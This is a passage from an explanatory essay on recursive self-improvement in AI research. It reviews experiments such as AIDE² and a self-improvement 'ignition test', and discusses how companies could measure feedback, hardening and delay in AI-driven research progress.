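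Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that improving a model by one index point is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the resulting gain in total research effort is proportional to the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. At the high end of the estimates, this share would have to exceed about 51% for the loop to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, even 100% would not quite be enough. Company accounts could supply the actual share, but no company publishes it.

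In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the feedback on a small scale. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the program that manages an AI research agent's work but doesn't change the underlying language model. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score on hidden tests from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

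In that run, however, the human-built agent proposed every rewrite, and the improved agents proposed none. The run therefore shows how far a fixed improver can get, which is evidence about hardening more than about feedback. The human-built agent found five of the seven improvements in its first 47 proposals and two in the next 52. That fits the idea that improvements get harder to find, but seven successes are too few to measure σ.

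Srikanth and colleagues then tried the missing step, which they call the ignition test. They tested whether the best agent from the first 50 steps could improve a copy of itself better than the human-built agent could. Each improver had three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got near its final score in about 20 steps and the human-built one took about 40, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and more runs would have been too expensive.

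A clear win for the new agent would have shown that the recursive gain is positive, but R_AI exceeds 1 only if that gain also outweighs the hardening. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a useful control for finding out why an agent has become a better improver. The same system revises itself twice on the same budget, once with the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen.

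Measuring hardening requires the opposite experiment, in which the improver stays the same and the system it works on gets better. A company could apply the same old model and the same budget to each new generation of its software, and record how much the software improves. METR has measured how quickly returns fall within a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost more at first, about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly.

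Estimating the remaining quantities requires records more than experiments. A company could estimate χ by tracking AI's contributions from the first test to the finished successor, and τ by recording the dates. R_AI depends on a and χ only through their product, so the company doesn't need to estimate them separately, though doing so would show where improvements get lost. Transfers between companies would be much harder to measure, because no company can randomize what its competitors learn.

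Past growth rates can't supply all of these numbers either. As Tadepalli explains, the level of technology has no natural unit, so historical data identify only ratios, such as the growth of efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Ratios are enough to locate the threshold, but to find the speed of an acceleration, a company would also need the delay and vσ, the yearly rate at which a lead wears away. With an R_AI of 1.2 and a half-year delay, a small lead could take 44 years to double or little more than two, depending on vσ.

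Any such measurement would also apply only to the systems the company measured. In Burtsev's scenario with a = 3, R_AI starts at 0.75, rises above 1 and falls below it again, even though the recursive gain stays constant. A new research method could push the limit further away and raise R_AI again.
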